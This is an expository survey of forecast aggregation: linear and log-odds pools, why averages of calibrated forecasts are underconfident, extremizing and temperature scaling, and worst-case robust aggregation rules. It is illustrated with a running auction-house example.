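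In an example from *Forecast Uncertainty, Disagreement, and the Linear Pool* (Knüppel and Krüger, 2021), a quantity is the sum of three independent parts, each with a variance of 1. One forecaster observes only the first part and another observes only the second, so each correctly states a variance of 2 for what remains unknown. The equally weighted pool has an average variance of 2.5, but the mean squared error of its central forecast is only 1.5. The excess of 1 is twice the forecasters' average disagreement of 0.5.

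The pooled distribution widens when the two forecasters are far apart. In this example, with equal weights, the size of their disagreement is unrelated to the size of the error, so the extra width does not reflect greater error. The auction house is different, because when Dora and Emil disagree, the probability really is 50%.

An equal average can be too wide and still score better than each forecaster in it. Krüger simulated three calibrated forecasters who each knew one part of a sum, and scored them with a measure that extends the Brier score to quantities, where lower is better. When the three were equally good, each scored 1.05 and their equal average scored 0.96. Someone who knew all three parts would have scored 0.68. When one forecaster was about 30% more accurate than the others, that forecaster scored 1.01 and the equal average scored 1.09, because the weaker forecasters diluted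 the best one, as Ada diluted Ben.

Real data partly support this. Krüger forecast the US dollar's exchange rate against four currencies by pooling ten distributions, each based on a different length of past data, from about one year to ten. Over 550 days, the pools were significantly underconfident for the Canadian dollar and the British pound, with equal weights and with two kinds of estimated weights. But the individual distributions may already have been too wide, so disagreement between them may not be the whole cause. Pools of two inflation forecasts, one from a survey and one from a statistical model, showed no significant miscalibration. Those two forecasts were usually similar, so the theory predicts only slight underconfidence, which would be hard to detect in about 100 quarters of data.

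### Overconfident sources

The theorem assumes that the sources are calibrated. Knüppel and Krüger consider a similar assumption most relevant for statistical models, because fitting a model to data tends to give it roughly the right variance. Many other sources are overconfident. *Ensembles of Overfit and Overconfident Forecasts* attributes their overconfidence to cognitive biases, incentives and the way some machine-learning methods work.

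Overconfidence and averaging push in opposite directions. Measure a source's overconfidence by how much its actual Brier score exceeds its implied score. Since averaging lowers the actual score by D and raises the implied score by D,

overconfidence of the pool = average overconfidence of the sources − 2D.

Suppose Dora and Emil are right as often as before but report 0.9 and 0.1 instead of 0.8 and 0.2. Each has an actual score of 0.170 and an implied score of 0.090, so their overconfidence is 0.080. The table shows the results when they disagree about 32% of the paintings, as before, and when they share more evidence and disagree about only 10%.

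| Reports | Paintings they disagree about | Average when both favor "genuine" | Right answer in that case | Sources' overconfidence | 2D | Pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or 0.2 | 32% | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0 | 0.058 | Underconfident by 0.058 |
| 0.9 or 0.1 | 32% | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.080 | 0.102 | Underconfident by 0.022 |
| 0.9 or 0.1 | 10% | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.080 | 0.032 | Overconfident by 0.048 |

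When the specialists' mistakes are independent, the average of their exaggerated reports has a Brier score of 0.119, almost as good as the best possible 0.118. The average of their honest reports has a worse score of 0.131. If the specialists disagreed about exactly 25% of the paintings, the caution added by averaging would cancel the exaggeration, and the average of their exaggerated reports would be perfectly calibrated. At 10%, they disagree too little for averaging to offset the exaggeration.

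Using data from experts who took part in a large risk study, Hora found that an equally weighted combination of overconfident experts can be better calibrated than the experts themselves. In data from training exercises, calibration improved quickly as the number of experts rose from one to five or six, and only modestly after that. A possible reason is that each additional source adds less disagreement. If every pair of sources differs by the same amount on average, the formula for disagreement gives n equally weighted sources (n − 1)/n of the disagreement of an unlimited number, which is half for two sources, 80% for five and 90% for ten.

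Gneiting and Ranjan think this offsetting helps explain why the linear pool succeeds so often in practice, since the distributions it combines are frequently too narrow. But Jose, Grushka-Cockayne and Lichtendahl (2014), in *Trimmed Opinion Pools and the Crowd's Calibration Problem*, find that a linear pool moves towards underconfidence as its members' forecasts become more diverse, and remains overconfident if the members are overconfident and not very diverse. Averaging therefore does little to correct sources that repeat the same exaggerated claim, however many there are.

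The same sources can also appear too cautious or too confident as a group, depending on how their forecasts are combined. *Ensembles of Overfit and Overconfident Forecasts* models sources that are overconfident and overfit, meaning that they have adapted to accidental features of their data. Taking the mean of their probability forecasts produces intervals that contain the true value too often, while taking the median produces intervals that contain it too rarely.

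Correcting each source before averaging can also make the average worse. Suppose the auction house taught Dora and Emil to report 0.8 instead of 0.9. Both would become calibrated, but if their mistakes were independent, the Brier score of their average would worsen from 0.119 to 0.131. Ranjan and Gneiting conclude that a linear pool needs recalibration even when every source is calibrated, so the correction has to come after the averaging.

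## How far should an average be moved towards 0 or 1?

When Dora and Emil both give a painting a probability of 0.8, it is genuine 94% of the time, so the auction house should move their average from 0.80 to 0.94. It can do this with a curve that has only one or two parameters, fitted to paintings whose origin it has since established.

### Curves with one or two parameters

On the log-odds scale, extremizing is a multiplication. With equal weights and a base rate of 50%, the generalized log-odds pool reduces to

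combined log odds = s × average log odds of the sources.

Two reports of 0.8 have average log odds of 1.386. Multiplying this by s = 2 gives 2.77, a probability of 0.94. This s also gives the correct probabilities of 0.50 and 0.06 for the other paintings, because the specialists' mistakes are independent.

The beta-transformed linear pool, which Ranjan and Gneiting proposed, starts from the weighted average of the probabilities, p. It passes p through the cumulative distribution function of a beta distribution, whose two parameters α and β set the shape of the curve:

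combined probability = ∫₀ᵖ xᵅ⁻¹(1 − x)ᵝ⁻¹ dx / ∫₀¹ xᵅ⁻¹(1 − x)ᵝ⁻¹ dx.

With α = β = 1, the average is unchanged. Larger equal values of α and β move it away from 0.5. For α = β = 3, the formula is 10p³ − 15p⁴ + 6p⁵, which turns the specialists' averages of 0.80, 0.50 and 0.20 into 0.942, 0.50 and 0.058. These are within about 0.001 of the right answers.

Karmarkar's curve (1978) multiplies the log odds of the average probability by a number a. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, found that this curve at a = 2.5 is hard to distinguish from the beta curve at α = β = 5. The choice between the two therefore matters little.

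The point from which the average is moved matters much more. Satopää and Ungar (2015), in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, consider a region where it rains on 20% of days and the average forecast for tomorrow is 0.30. The sources have found evidence of rain, so the forecast should rise, even though it is closer to 0 than to 1. Doubling the log odds of 0.30 lowers the forecast to 0.16, whereas doubling their distance from the log odds of the base rate raises it to 0.42. The beta curve needs unequal parameters here, since α = β = 2 lowers 0.30 to 0.22, while α = 2 and β = 3 raise it to 0.35.

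A forecaster who doesn't know the base rate can estimate it together with the strength. Multiplying out the general formula gives

combined log odds = (1 − s)L₀ + s × average log odds,

where L₀ is the log odds of the base rate. This is a logistic regression of past outcomes on the average log odds. The slope is s, and the intercept then determines L₀ (unless s is exactly 1, when L₀ drops out).

### A test on geopolitical questions

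*Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) is the best-known test of the one-parameter version. It used predictions of 69 geopolitical events from more than 1,300 forecasters. The extremized log-odds pool was more accurate than several widely used methods. Even without extremizing, averaging log odds was more accurate than averaging probabilities or taking the median, though some of the more complex methods were more accurate still.

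*Aggregating forecasts*, a web post on pooling methods, reports that the strength with the best Brier score in this study lay between 1.16 and 3.92. The log-odds pool of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.95 is 0.80. A strength of 1.16 moves it to 0.84, and a strength of 3.92 moves it to 0.996. Moving the average too far hurts the score more than moving it too little. Forecasting 0.996 when 0.84 is right worsens the expected log score by 0.46, while forecasting 0.84 when 0.996 is right worsens it by 0.16.

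In the Gaussian model of overlapping clues, the multiplier for a large crowd is close to 1/r, where r is the correlation. If the forecasters were calibrated, multipliers of 1.16 and 3.92 would correspond to correlations of about 0.86 and 0.26. But a high fitted multiplier could also mean that the individual forecasters were underconfident, and we can't tell from the fit alone which explanation is right.

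Even one parameter is hard to estimate from 69 questions, because there are only 69 outcomes to fit it to, even with 1,300 forecasters. Suppose that the pool gives 0.8 or 0.2 on every question and that the right strength is 2. The standard error of a fitted strength is then 1/√(69 × 0.94 × 0.06 × 1.386²), or about 0.37. A typical 95% interval would run from 1.3 to 2.7, so a pooled forecast of 0.8 could be corrected to anywhere from about 0.86 to 0.98. More forecasters per question would not narrow this range much.

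### Random error and separate knowledge

*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) gives two explanations for why averages need extremizing. The first is that random errors pull the average towards 0.5, because probabilities can't go beyond 0 or 1. Suppose the right probability is 0.90, which is odds of 9 to 1. One forecaster gives the right odds, another gives odds three times too low (3 to 1), and a third gives odds three times too high (27 to 1). Their probabilities are 0.90, 0.75 and 0.96, which average 0.87 because the third forecaster's error changes the probability less than the second's. The median and the log-odds pool both give 0.90. This may partly explain why log odds did better than probabilities in the geopolitical data.

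The other explanation is that each forecaster lacks some of the information that the group has. A careful forecaster allows for her own ignorance and stays closer to 0.5 than she would if she knew everything the group knows. Taking the median or averaging log odds does not correct this. An average of probabilities therefore has both distortions, and generally needs to be moved further towards 0 or 1 than an average of log odds.

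These explanations lead to different methods. Averaging on a suitable scale is enough if forecasts differ only through random error around a correct value, but it loses information if they differ because people know different things. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2016), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, consider the random-error explanation implausible because it requires all forecasters to apply the same procedure to the same data and make many small mistakes. They also object that fitting an extremizing factor to past data risks overfitting and does not explain the factor's size.

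Their alternative starts from the total evidence bearing on an event. The evidence consists of many tiny positive and negative pieces, and the event happens if the total, X, is above zero. X is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, so the base rate is 50%. A forecaster sees a share δ of the evidence, with sum Xᵢ and variance δ. The part she hasn't seen has mean 0 and variance 1 − δ, so her probability is

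pᵢ = Φ(Xᵢ/√(1 − δ)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal.

The right amount of extremizing follows from this set-up. Suppose n forecasters each see a share δ, and any two have a fraction λ of their evidence in common. By symmetry, the best estimate of X is c times the sum of all the Xᵢ, and its error must be uncorrelated with each Xᵢ. The covariance of X with Xᵢ is δ, and the covariance of the estimate with Xᵢ is cδ(1 + (n − 1)λ). Setting them equal gives c = 1/(1 + (n − 1)λ). The estimate is therefore m times the average of the Xᵢ, with

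m = n/(1 + (n − 1)λ).

This is the multiplier from the Gaussian model of clues, with shared evidence in place of correlation given the answer. The estimate accounts for a variance of mδ and leaves 1 − mδ unexplained, so

combined probability = Φ(m × √((1 − δ)/(1 − mδ)) × average of Φ⁻¹(pᵢ)).

For five forecasters who all report 0.6, the results are as follows.

| Share of the evidence each has seen | No overlap | 30% in common | All in common |
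|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| 10% | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

How far to move the average depends on how much the forecasters' evidence overlaps, as in the model of clues, and on how much each forecaster knows. The more evidence the group has seen, the less remains that could reverse the total. If five forecasters each hold a different fifth of the evidence, the group holds all of it, so their five reports together determine the answer even though each is uncertain.

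We can't infer either quantity from five reports of 0.6, but past forecasts give some guidance. A calibrated forecaster who knows more gives more varied forecasts. Satopää and Ungar prove that the best combination of calibrated forecasts varies at least as much as the forecasts of the most varied source. The average of Dora's and Emil's forecasts varies less than Dora's forecasts alone, so it can't be the best combination.

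Evidence from forecasting tournaments supports the distinction between error and missing information. In *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues split the accuracy gains of several methods into the parts due to less bias, less noise and more information. Simple averaging worked almost entirely by reducing noise, while prediction markets and Bayesian methods gained in all three ways. Tetlock and Gardner, cited by Lichtendahl and colleagues, found that extremizing helps little with teams of superforecasters, the best performers in such tournaments, when the members share information well. The model predicts this, since sharing raises λ.

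### Moving the average towards the base rate

Sometimes the average is already too far from the base rate. Lichtendahl and colleagues show this with an example in which two analysts estimate the chance that a borrower will default on a loan. Before seeing any data, the analysts treat every default rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, so their prior is 0.5. After seeing d defaults among n similar loans, an analyst should report (d + 1)/(n + 2).

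Each analyst looks at two loans. One sees two defaults and reports 0.75, and the other sees one and reports 0.50, so the average is 0.625. If the four loans are all different, the analysts saw three defaults in four loans, and the right answer is 4/6, or 0.67. But if they both looked at one of the loans, that loan must have defaulted, because the first analyst saw only defaults. Together they then saw two defaults in three loans, and the right answer is 3/5, or 0.60. The average counts the shared default twice, so the bank should move it towards 0.5.

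This is consistent with the proof that averages of calibrated forecasts are too cautious, because the proof is about all the forecasts taken together. If both analysts had seen only defaults, the right answer would have been 0.80 with a shared loan and 0.83 without one, both above their average of 0.75.

A low base rate can have the same effect even if the sources share no evidence. In another of Lichtendahl and colleagues' models, two experts with separate evidence estimate the chance that a new product makes a profit. If the prior is 0.19 and they report 0.36 and 0.10, the average is 0.23, but the model gives 0.21. Evidence against a rare event can lower its probability only a little, so averaging probabilities gives too much influence to the expert who found evidence for it. Averaging log odds gives 0.20, which has to be moved slightly away from the prior. Whether to extremize can therefore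 depend on whether probabilities or log odds were averaged.

Lichtendahl and colleagues tested their approach on two datasets. One covers about 1.06 million home loans that the US mortgage company Fannie Mae acquired in 2007, of which 8.5% defaulted. The other covers 72,983 used cars that the retailer Carvana bought, of which 12.3% were defective. They trained three models on each dataset (a logistic regression, a random forest and boosted decision trees) and combined their probabilities. The table gives log scores on data held out from the fitting, where lower is better.

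| Method | Loans | Used cars |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, the best single model | 0.2337 | 0.2946 |
| Equal average of the three models | 0.2347 | 0.2966 |
| Linear pool with fitted weights | 0.2330 | 0.2932 |
| Beta-transformed linear pool with fitted weights | 0.2359 | 0.2953 |
| Log-odds pool | 0.2329 | 0.2928 |
| Lichtendahl and colleagues' rule | 0.2327 | 0.2925 |

Their rule came first on both, but only by 0.0002 and 0.0003. They chose one of its parameters by the rule's score on the held-out data, which could account for some of that lead. The beta curve's result is odd because the curve leaves the linear pool unchanged when α = β = 1, so fitting it freely to a million loans should have done at least about as well as using no curve. The restrictions or the fitting method may explain the result, rather than the idea of using a beta curve.

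The rule moved the equal average away from the base rate for about 80% of the loans and cars, and towards it for the other 20%. Those 20% are weak evidence for deliberately shrinking an average, because the rule also changed the relative weights. It gave most weight to the boosted trees, so the combination tended to move towards the base rate whenever their forecast was closer to it than the other two were.

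The rule hardly moved the average towards 0 or 1. Its fitted coefficients add up to 1.06 for the loans and 1.08 for the cars, on a scale close to plain probability over most of its range. Such a small adjustment is expected when the three models learned from the same records. A much larger factor may be needed for human forecasters who read different things.

### Recalibrating before or after pooling

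The correction so far has been applied to the average, but one could instead recalibrate each source and then average. With a log-odds pool and one common factor s, the order makes no difference, because multiplying every source's log odds by s multiplies their average by s. With a linear pool, the order can change which side of 0.5 the result falls on. For example, forecasts of 0.97, 0.30 and 0.30 average 0.52. Doubling the log odds of that average gives 0.55, whereas doubling the log odds of each forecast first gives 0.999, 0.16 and 0.16, which average 0.44.

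Neural networks are a convenient test case because engineers can train an ensemble, or many copies of a network, from different random starting points, average the copies' probabilities, and fit a correction to thousands of labelled pictures. The usual correction is temperature scaling, which divides the log odds by a number called the temperature. For yes-or-no questions, applying it to the average is the same as using Karmarkar's curve with *a* equal to 1 divided by the temperature.

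In *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, Rahaman and Thiery (2020) found that averaging networks' predictions improves calibration only if the networks are overconfident, although many researchers at the time believed that it did so in general. Rahaman and Thiery trained 30 networks on each of three image datasets, and the average was consistently less confident than the individual networks.

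The damage was clearest with mixup, a training method that blends pairs of pictures and their labels and tends to produce underconfident networks. For one family of networks trained this way on pictures from 100 classes, averaging raised the calibration error from 4.9% to 9.1%. Rahaman and Thiery recommended averaging first and then fitting a single temperature to the result. When training pictures were scarce, this method could halve the calibration error of an ordinary ensemble. More flexible corrections overfitted the small sets of pictures available for calibration.

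Wu and Gales (2021), in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?*, show that calibrating the members doesn't calibrate the ensemble when there are many classes to choose from, either. Call the probability that a forecaster gives to its chosen class its confidence. An ensemble's confidence can't exceed the average confidence of its members, since each member gives its own favourite class at least as much probability as it gives the ensemble's choice. If the members are calibrated, their average confidence equals their average accuracy, so an ensemble that is more accurate than they are must be underconfident. (The proof compares them on the same group of pictures.)

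The same pattern appeared in climate forecasting. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025) used ensembles of neural networks to predict El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific. The individual networks were well calibrated, but the ensembles had larger calibration errors than almost all of their members. Temperature scaling of the ensemble brought the error back into the members' range and removed a deficit in the Brier and log scores of short-range forecasts.

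Other results are mixed. *Investigating Deep Learning Model Calibration for Classification Problems in Mechanics* (2022) found that scaling after averaging helped only inconsistently, while scaling before averaging did much worse than averaging alone on one dataset, which concerned cracks in materials. *On Power Laws in Deep Ensembles* (2020) found almost no difference between the two orders, though scaling before averaging was slightly better in most cases.

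Differences in what the temperature was fitted to help reconcile these findings. *On Power Laws in Deep Ensembles* chose the temperature that gave the ensemble its best score, even when applying it to the members first. This let the members be overconfident by the amount needed to offset the underconfidence that averaging adds. Fitting a separate temperature to each network's own record removes that useful overconfidence. The auction house would make the same mistake if it taught Dora and Emil to stop exaggerating. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) calls these options individual and shared temperatures. It notes that scaling before averaging, unlike scaling afterwards, can change which class the ensemble chooses, as in the example of 0.97, 0.30 and 0.30.

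Ma, Huang and colleagues (2021) object in *Improving Uncertainty Calibration of Deep Neural Networks* that scaling after averaging ignores the individual members. Two reports of 0.6 have the same average as reports of 0.9 and 0.3, so a curve fitted to the average gives both pairs the same probability. But if the sources are independent and the prior is 0.5, the correct probabilities are 0.69 for the first pair and 0.79 for the second. A log-odds pool with a strength of 2 gets both right.

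*JUCAL* (2026) keeps the linear pool and adds a second parameter to temperature scaling. The first parameter scales every network's log odds, and the second adjusts how much the networks disagree before the method averages their probabilities. It fits both to the performance of the final average, so it can correct general overconfidence and misleading disagreement separately.

Simple corrections are useful when few outcomes are known, because more flexible curves overfit more easily on limited data. For this reason, *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026) uses a single temperature to correct the probabilities that aggregation methods produce from many human annotators' labels. It also tries mixing several of these methods before fitting the temperature, because one method's overconfidence may offset another's underconfidence.

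### A correction that changes over time

A fitted strength is an average over the past, so it becomes wrong if the forecasters start to share more information, or if some leave and better ones join. In *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions*, Wu and Griffin (2026) let the curve change after each outcome. They work with forecasts of quantities, and their curves act on the percentage of the forecast distribution that lies below the true value. They use either the beta curve or a spline, a more flexible curve made of several joined pieces.

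Their basic method nudges the curve's parameters in the direction that would have most improved the latest log score. Another version adds a neural network that adjusts the curve to the shape of the current forecast, so it can respond to a change before bad results accumulate, such as when a shift in the pool's weights widens the forecast distribution.

Wu and Griffin also derive how much any such curve improves the expected log score. The improvement is the pool's distance from perfect calibration minus the chosen curve's distance from the ideal curve. Both distances are Kullback–Leibler divergences, which measure how much two distributions differ. A curve can therefore improve a nearly calibrated pool only slightly, and a badly chosen curve makes the pool's score worse.

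In their simulations, the neural network version had the best log scores when the miscalibration switched between two regimes, and the spline corrected irregular errors that the beta curve could not. They then applied the methods to nine exchange rates and US inflation. Recalibration improved calibration in both applications, but accuracy improved most clearly where the original forecasts were badly calibrated, as the formula implies.

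The same idea carries over to yes-or-no questions. For a log-odds pool with a base rate of 50%, the log score improves fastest if the strength changes by

step size × (outcome − combined probability) × average log odds.

Suppose the auction house uses a strength of 2 and a step size of 0.05, and both specialists report 0.8, which gives a combined probability of 0.94. If the painting is genuine, the strength rises by 0.004. If it is a forgery, the strength falls by 0.065, or 16 times as much. The two movements cancel when there are 16 genuine paintings for every forgery, as a probability of 0.94 implies. An auction house that learns the truth about hundreds of paintings a year could follow a gradual change this way. With 69 geopolitical questions, which are barely enough to estimate even a fixed strength, most of the movement would be noise.

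## Which rule is safest when the overlap between sources is unknown?

With a record of past paintings, the auction house can fit the right strength. If it has only just hired Dora and Emil, it has no record and doesn't know whether they rely on the same evidence. It can still look for the rule whose worst performance, across all the ways their evidence could overlap, is least bad. *Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2017) applied this approach, called worst-case analysis, to probability forecasts. The auction house chooses a rule for combining the reports, then an imaginary adversary who knows the rule chooses how the sources' evidence is related to make the rule do as badly as possible.

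Neyman and Roughgarden (2022), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, judge a rule by how much it reduces the squared error compared with stating the prior. They divide this by the reduction available to someone who had all the sources' evidence and knew how the sources were related. If Dora's and Emil's mistakes are independent, the Brier score is 0.250 for the prior of 0.5, 0.118 for the best possible combination and 0.131 for the average. The average therefore achieves (0.250 − 0.131)/(0.250 − 0.118), or 90%, of the possible reduction. Either specialist alone achieves 68%.

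### Two coins

If the adversary can choose any relationship, no rule can guarantee any of the achievable improvement over the prior. Suppose two people each toss a fair coin, see only their own, and estimate the probability that the coins show different faces, a relationship called XOR ("exclusive or"). Each person has to report 0.5 whatever they see, although together they would know the answer. A rule that receives only these two reports can't improve on the prior.

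Chen and colleagues use a related measure, regret, which is a rule's Brier score minus the best achievable one. For two sources with unrestricted dependence, always answering 0.5 guarantees a regret of at most 0.25, even though it ignores the sources. No rule can guarantee less, because in the coin example the best achievable score is 0, answering 0.5 scores 0.25, and any other answer scores worse on average.

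A rule can guarantee much lower regret if the adversary has less freedom. When two sources are independent given the answer and only the prior is unknown, the lowest regret a rule can guarantee is between 0.0225 and 0.0226. Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Robust Forecast Aggregation*, found a nearly optimal rule for this case by computer search, and Chen and colleagues came as close to the optimum with a simple formula that combines log odds. The lowest guaranteed regret is also 0.0225 when one source knows everything the other knows, as Ben did with Ada, but nobody knows which source that is. So not knowing the prior adds little regret compared with not knowing anything about the overlap.

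### Diminishing returns

Neyman and Roughgarden exclude cases like the coins by assuming diminishing returns. In the simplest version, a source's evidence must improve the forecast at least as much on its own as it does when other evidence is known. The coins violate this because the second coin is useless alone but determines the answer once the first is known.

If each source improves the forecast no more when added to other sources than it would alone, trusting one of k sources at random achieves, on average, at least 1/k of the improvement possible with all the sources' evidence. When the evidence is added one source at a time, the total improvement is at most the sum of the k separate improvements, so their average is at least 1/k of the total.

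No rule can guarantee more than 1/k under this condition, because the adversary can mix the coins with easier questions. Suppose that on half the questions each source's evidence reveals the answer, and on the other half each source's evidence is one of the two coins. Everyone knows which kind each question is. One source's evidence gives half the achievable improvement and the other's adds the remaining half, so the condition holds. Every rule fails on the coin questions, so none can guarantee more than 50% of the achievable improvement.

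Neyman and Roughgarden therefore use a stronger condition, which they call projective substitutes. It requires that one group of sources can predict another group's forecast at least as accurately after both groups learn the evidence of one more source. The coins violate this too. The holder of the first coin knows that the holder of the second will report 0.5. If the second holder also sees the first coin, her forecast becomes 0 or 1, and the first holder can no longer predict it.

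The stronger condition still allows many kinds of overlap. It holds whenever the quantity to forecast is a sum of independent pieces of evidence and each source has some of the pieces, no matter which sources have which pieces. The table gives the share of the achievable improvement that each rule guarantees under this condition, and the limits on what any rule could guarantee.

| Sources | One source at random | Average | Limit if the prior is unknown | Average moved away from a known prior | Limit if the prior is known |
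|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 71% | 71% | 76% | 76% |
| 3 | 33% | 52% | 56% | 60% | 75% |
| 5 | 20% | 34% | 36% | 41% | 56% |
| 7 | 14% | 25% | 27% | 31% | 44% |

With many sources, averaging guarantees about 1.87/k, and extremizing from a known prior guarantees about 2.60/k. Without the prior, no rule can guarantee more than about 2/k, so averaging is close to the best possible. Even in the worst case, averaging beats a source picked at random, because either the sources disagree a lot and averaging gains from their disagreement, or they disagree only a little and the condition implies that each is already fairly accurate.

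These results are about forecasts of quantities, which include yes-or-no outcomes counted as 1 or 0, so the guarantees apply to probabilities wherever the condition holds. The limits may not apply to probabilities, because the examples used to establish them involve other quantities, and a rule designed for probabilities might do better.

### Guarantees and typical results

Typical results can be far better than the guarantee. Dora and Emil satisfy the condition both when their mistakes are independent and when they rely on exactly the same evidence. For two sources, Neyman and Roughgarden's factor moves the average 1.29 times as far from the prior, which turns 0.80 into 0.89.

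| Rule | Guarantee for two sources | Dora and Emil, independent mistakes | Dora and Emil, same evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One source at random | 50% | 68% | 100% |
| Average | 71% | 90% | 100% |
| Average moved 1.29 times as far from the prior | 76% | 99% | 92% |

If the specialists share all their evidence, the rule with the best guarantee comes second to the plain average, so an auction house that thinks heavy overlap is likely could reasonably prefer the average. The guarantees also shrink as the number of sources grows, because more sources can hold more evidence that the average fails to use. Averaging more sources doesn't necessarily make the forecast worse.

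A rule with a good guarantee can still be miscalibrated. When both specialists report 0.8, the extremized forecast is 0.89. The right answer is 0.94 if their mistakes are independent and 0.80 if they have the same evidence, so the forecast is too cautious in the first case and too confident in the second. The guarantees also assume that each source correctly reports what its own evidence implies, so they don't cover sources that exaggerate.

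### Why the prior matters

Suppose a company has five regional managers. Each knows the sales of one region and assumes that each of the others sold the usual 10 million. The regions actually sold 12, 13, 9, 11 and 15 million, or 60 million in total. The managers therefore forecast totals of 52, 53, 49, 51 and 55 million, which average 52 million.

Someone who knows that the usual total is 50 can add up the forecasts' differences from it (2, 3, −1, 1 and 5) to get 10, which gives the correct total of 60. Someone who doesn't know it can't do this, because the same five forecasts could come from a company that usually sells 60 million and has had a bad year. Neyman and Roughgarden prove that, with normally distributed sales, no rule can beat the plain average for every possible prior. The average achieves 1 − (4/5)² = 36% of the possible improvement, which is the limit for five sources in the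 table above.

The right factor is therefore five when the prior is known and the managers have separate evidence. But if all five managers had seen the sales figures for the whole company, every forecast would already be correct. Moving their average d times as far from the prior would then produce an error of d − 1 times the distance between the prior and the truth. A factor of two would be no more accurate than the prior alone, and a factor of five would give 16 times the prior's squared error. A factor that is too small only loses part of the improvement.

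For this reason, the safest factor stays below two no matter how many sources there are. Neyman and Roughgarden's formula gives 1.29 for two sources and 1.53 for five, and approaches √3 (about 1.73) as the number of sources grows.

Data from Metaculus, a public forecasting site, give some idea of how this factor performs in practice. The table compares methods on 899 yes-or-no questions with known answers, with recent forecasts weighted more heavily. Always forecasting 36%, the share of questions that turned out "yes", gives a Brier score of 0.230.

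| Method | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| Average of probabilities | 0.122 | 0.392 |
| Median | 0.121 | 0.381 |
| Average of log odds | 0.116 | 0.370 |
| Log odds moved away from 50%, factor fitted to these questions (1.55) | 0.111 | 0.350 |
| Log odds moved away from 50%, factor from the theory | 0.111 | 0.351 |
| Log odds moved away from 36%, factor from the theory | 0.106 | 0.340 |

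The factor from the theory did as well as one fitted to the test questions themselves. Extremizing the average away from 50% improved the Brier score by 0.005, and extremizing away from 36% instead improved it by another 0.005. A forecaster would not have known the 36% in advance, but could have estimated it from past questions. The test also applies the factor to log odds, whereas the theory covers only averages of the forecasts themselves. The result therefore supports the factor on questions like these, but doesn't confirm the theory behind it.

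### Relying on the best source

*Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* (De Oliveira, Ishii and Lin, 2026) uses a different worst-case analysis and recommends relying on only one source. Its example is a health agency whose patients are equally likely to have Covid or flu. A treatment is worth 30 to a Covid patient and −20 to a flu patient. One study shows that 90% of Covid patients and 50% of flu patients cough. Another shows that 50% of Covid patients and 90% of flu patients have a fever. Nobody has studied the two symptoms together.

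Treating everyone who coughs is worth (0.9 × 30 − 0.5 × 20)/2 = 8.5 per patient, however the symptoms are related. Treating everyone without a fever is worth 6.5. If the symptoms were independent given the disease, the best policy would be to treat everyone except patients who have a fever and no cough, which would be worth 8.75. But if the symptoms are related, this policy could treat 90% of Covid patients and 60% of flu patients, and it would then be worth only 7.5. By choosing it over treating everyone who coughs, the agency would risk losing 1 per patient to gain 0.25.

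De Oliveira and colleagues prove that no policy using both symptoms can guarantee more than 8.5. Their result applies to any choice between two actions when there are two possible states of the world, such as Covid and flu. The adversary can choose a relationship between the symptoms that makes the best policy using both no better than following one symptom for some patients and the other for the rest. Such a mixture can't be worth more than following the better symptom for everyone.

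This seems to contradict the case for averaging, but the assumptions differ in several ways:

- The agency knows the prior and how reliable each symptom is, so it can tell which one is best. Neyman and Roughgarden's rules receive only the forecasts and, in some versions, the prior.
- The adversary can choose any relationship that fits the two studies, including ones that violate diminishing returns.
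- The agency wants the highest guaranteed payoff, not the highest share of what was achievable. If the symptoms overlap so much that combining them gains nothing, ignoring one costs nothing. (This can't be the whole explanation, because de Oliveira and colleagues cite a related result for equally good sources. There, following one at random is optimal for the guaranteed payoff and also for the smallest shortfall from the best achievable payoff.)
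- The agency has only two options, while a forecaster can state any probability.

With more options, the best guarantee can require more sources. Suppose the agency also has a flu treatment, worth 30 to a flu patient and −20 to a Covid patient, and can give either treatment, both or neither. Using one symptom for both decisions guarantees 8.5 + 6.5 = 15, while using cough for the Covid treatment and fever for the flu treatment guarantees 17. With two possible states, an agency with n options needs at most n − 1 sources for the best guarantee. Someone who publishes a probability for many users, each with a different threshold for acting, is in effect choosing among many options, so the result gives them no general reason to rely on one source.

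This approach doesn't require extremizing, even with more options. For two possible states, there is always an optimal policy whose action lies between the most extreme actions that the sources would recommend separately. If both specialists' reports led to the same decision about a painting, this policy would make that decision too, even if a bolder one would be best at a probability of 0.94.

### Asking the sources more questions

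The rules so far use only one forecast from each source, which limits even someone who knows exactly how the evidence overlaps.

Suppose five sources each see a private signal and one signal shared by all. The six signals are independent, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the quantity to forecast is their sum. Each source reports its private signal plus the shared one. Adding the reports counts the shared signal five times, while averaging them keeps only a fifth of each private signal. The sum of the reports has a variance of 30 and a covariance of 10 with the true total, whose variance is 6. If the signals are normally distributed, the best possible rule therefore achieves 10²/(30 × 6), or 56%, of the achievable improvement. The same calculation for k sources gives 4k/(k + 1)². Neyman proves that no rule can guarantee more than this, even if its designer knows how the evidence overlaps.

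*Robust forecast aggregation via additional queries* (Frongillo, Monroe and colleagues, 2025) shows that one more question, asking one source to predict another's report, removes the problem in this example. The source knows the shared signal but not the other's private signal, so its prediction equals the shared signal. Subtracting that from each report leaves the private signals, and adding the shared and private signals gives the exact total.

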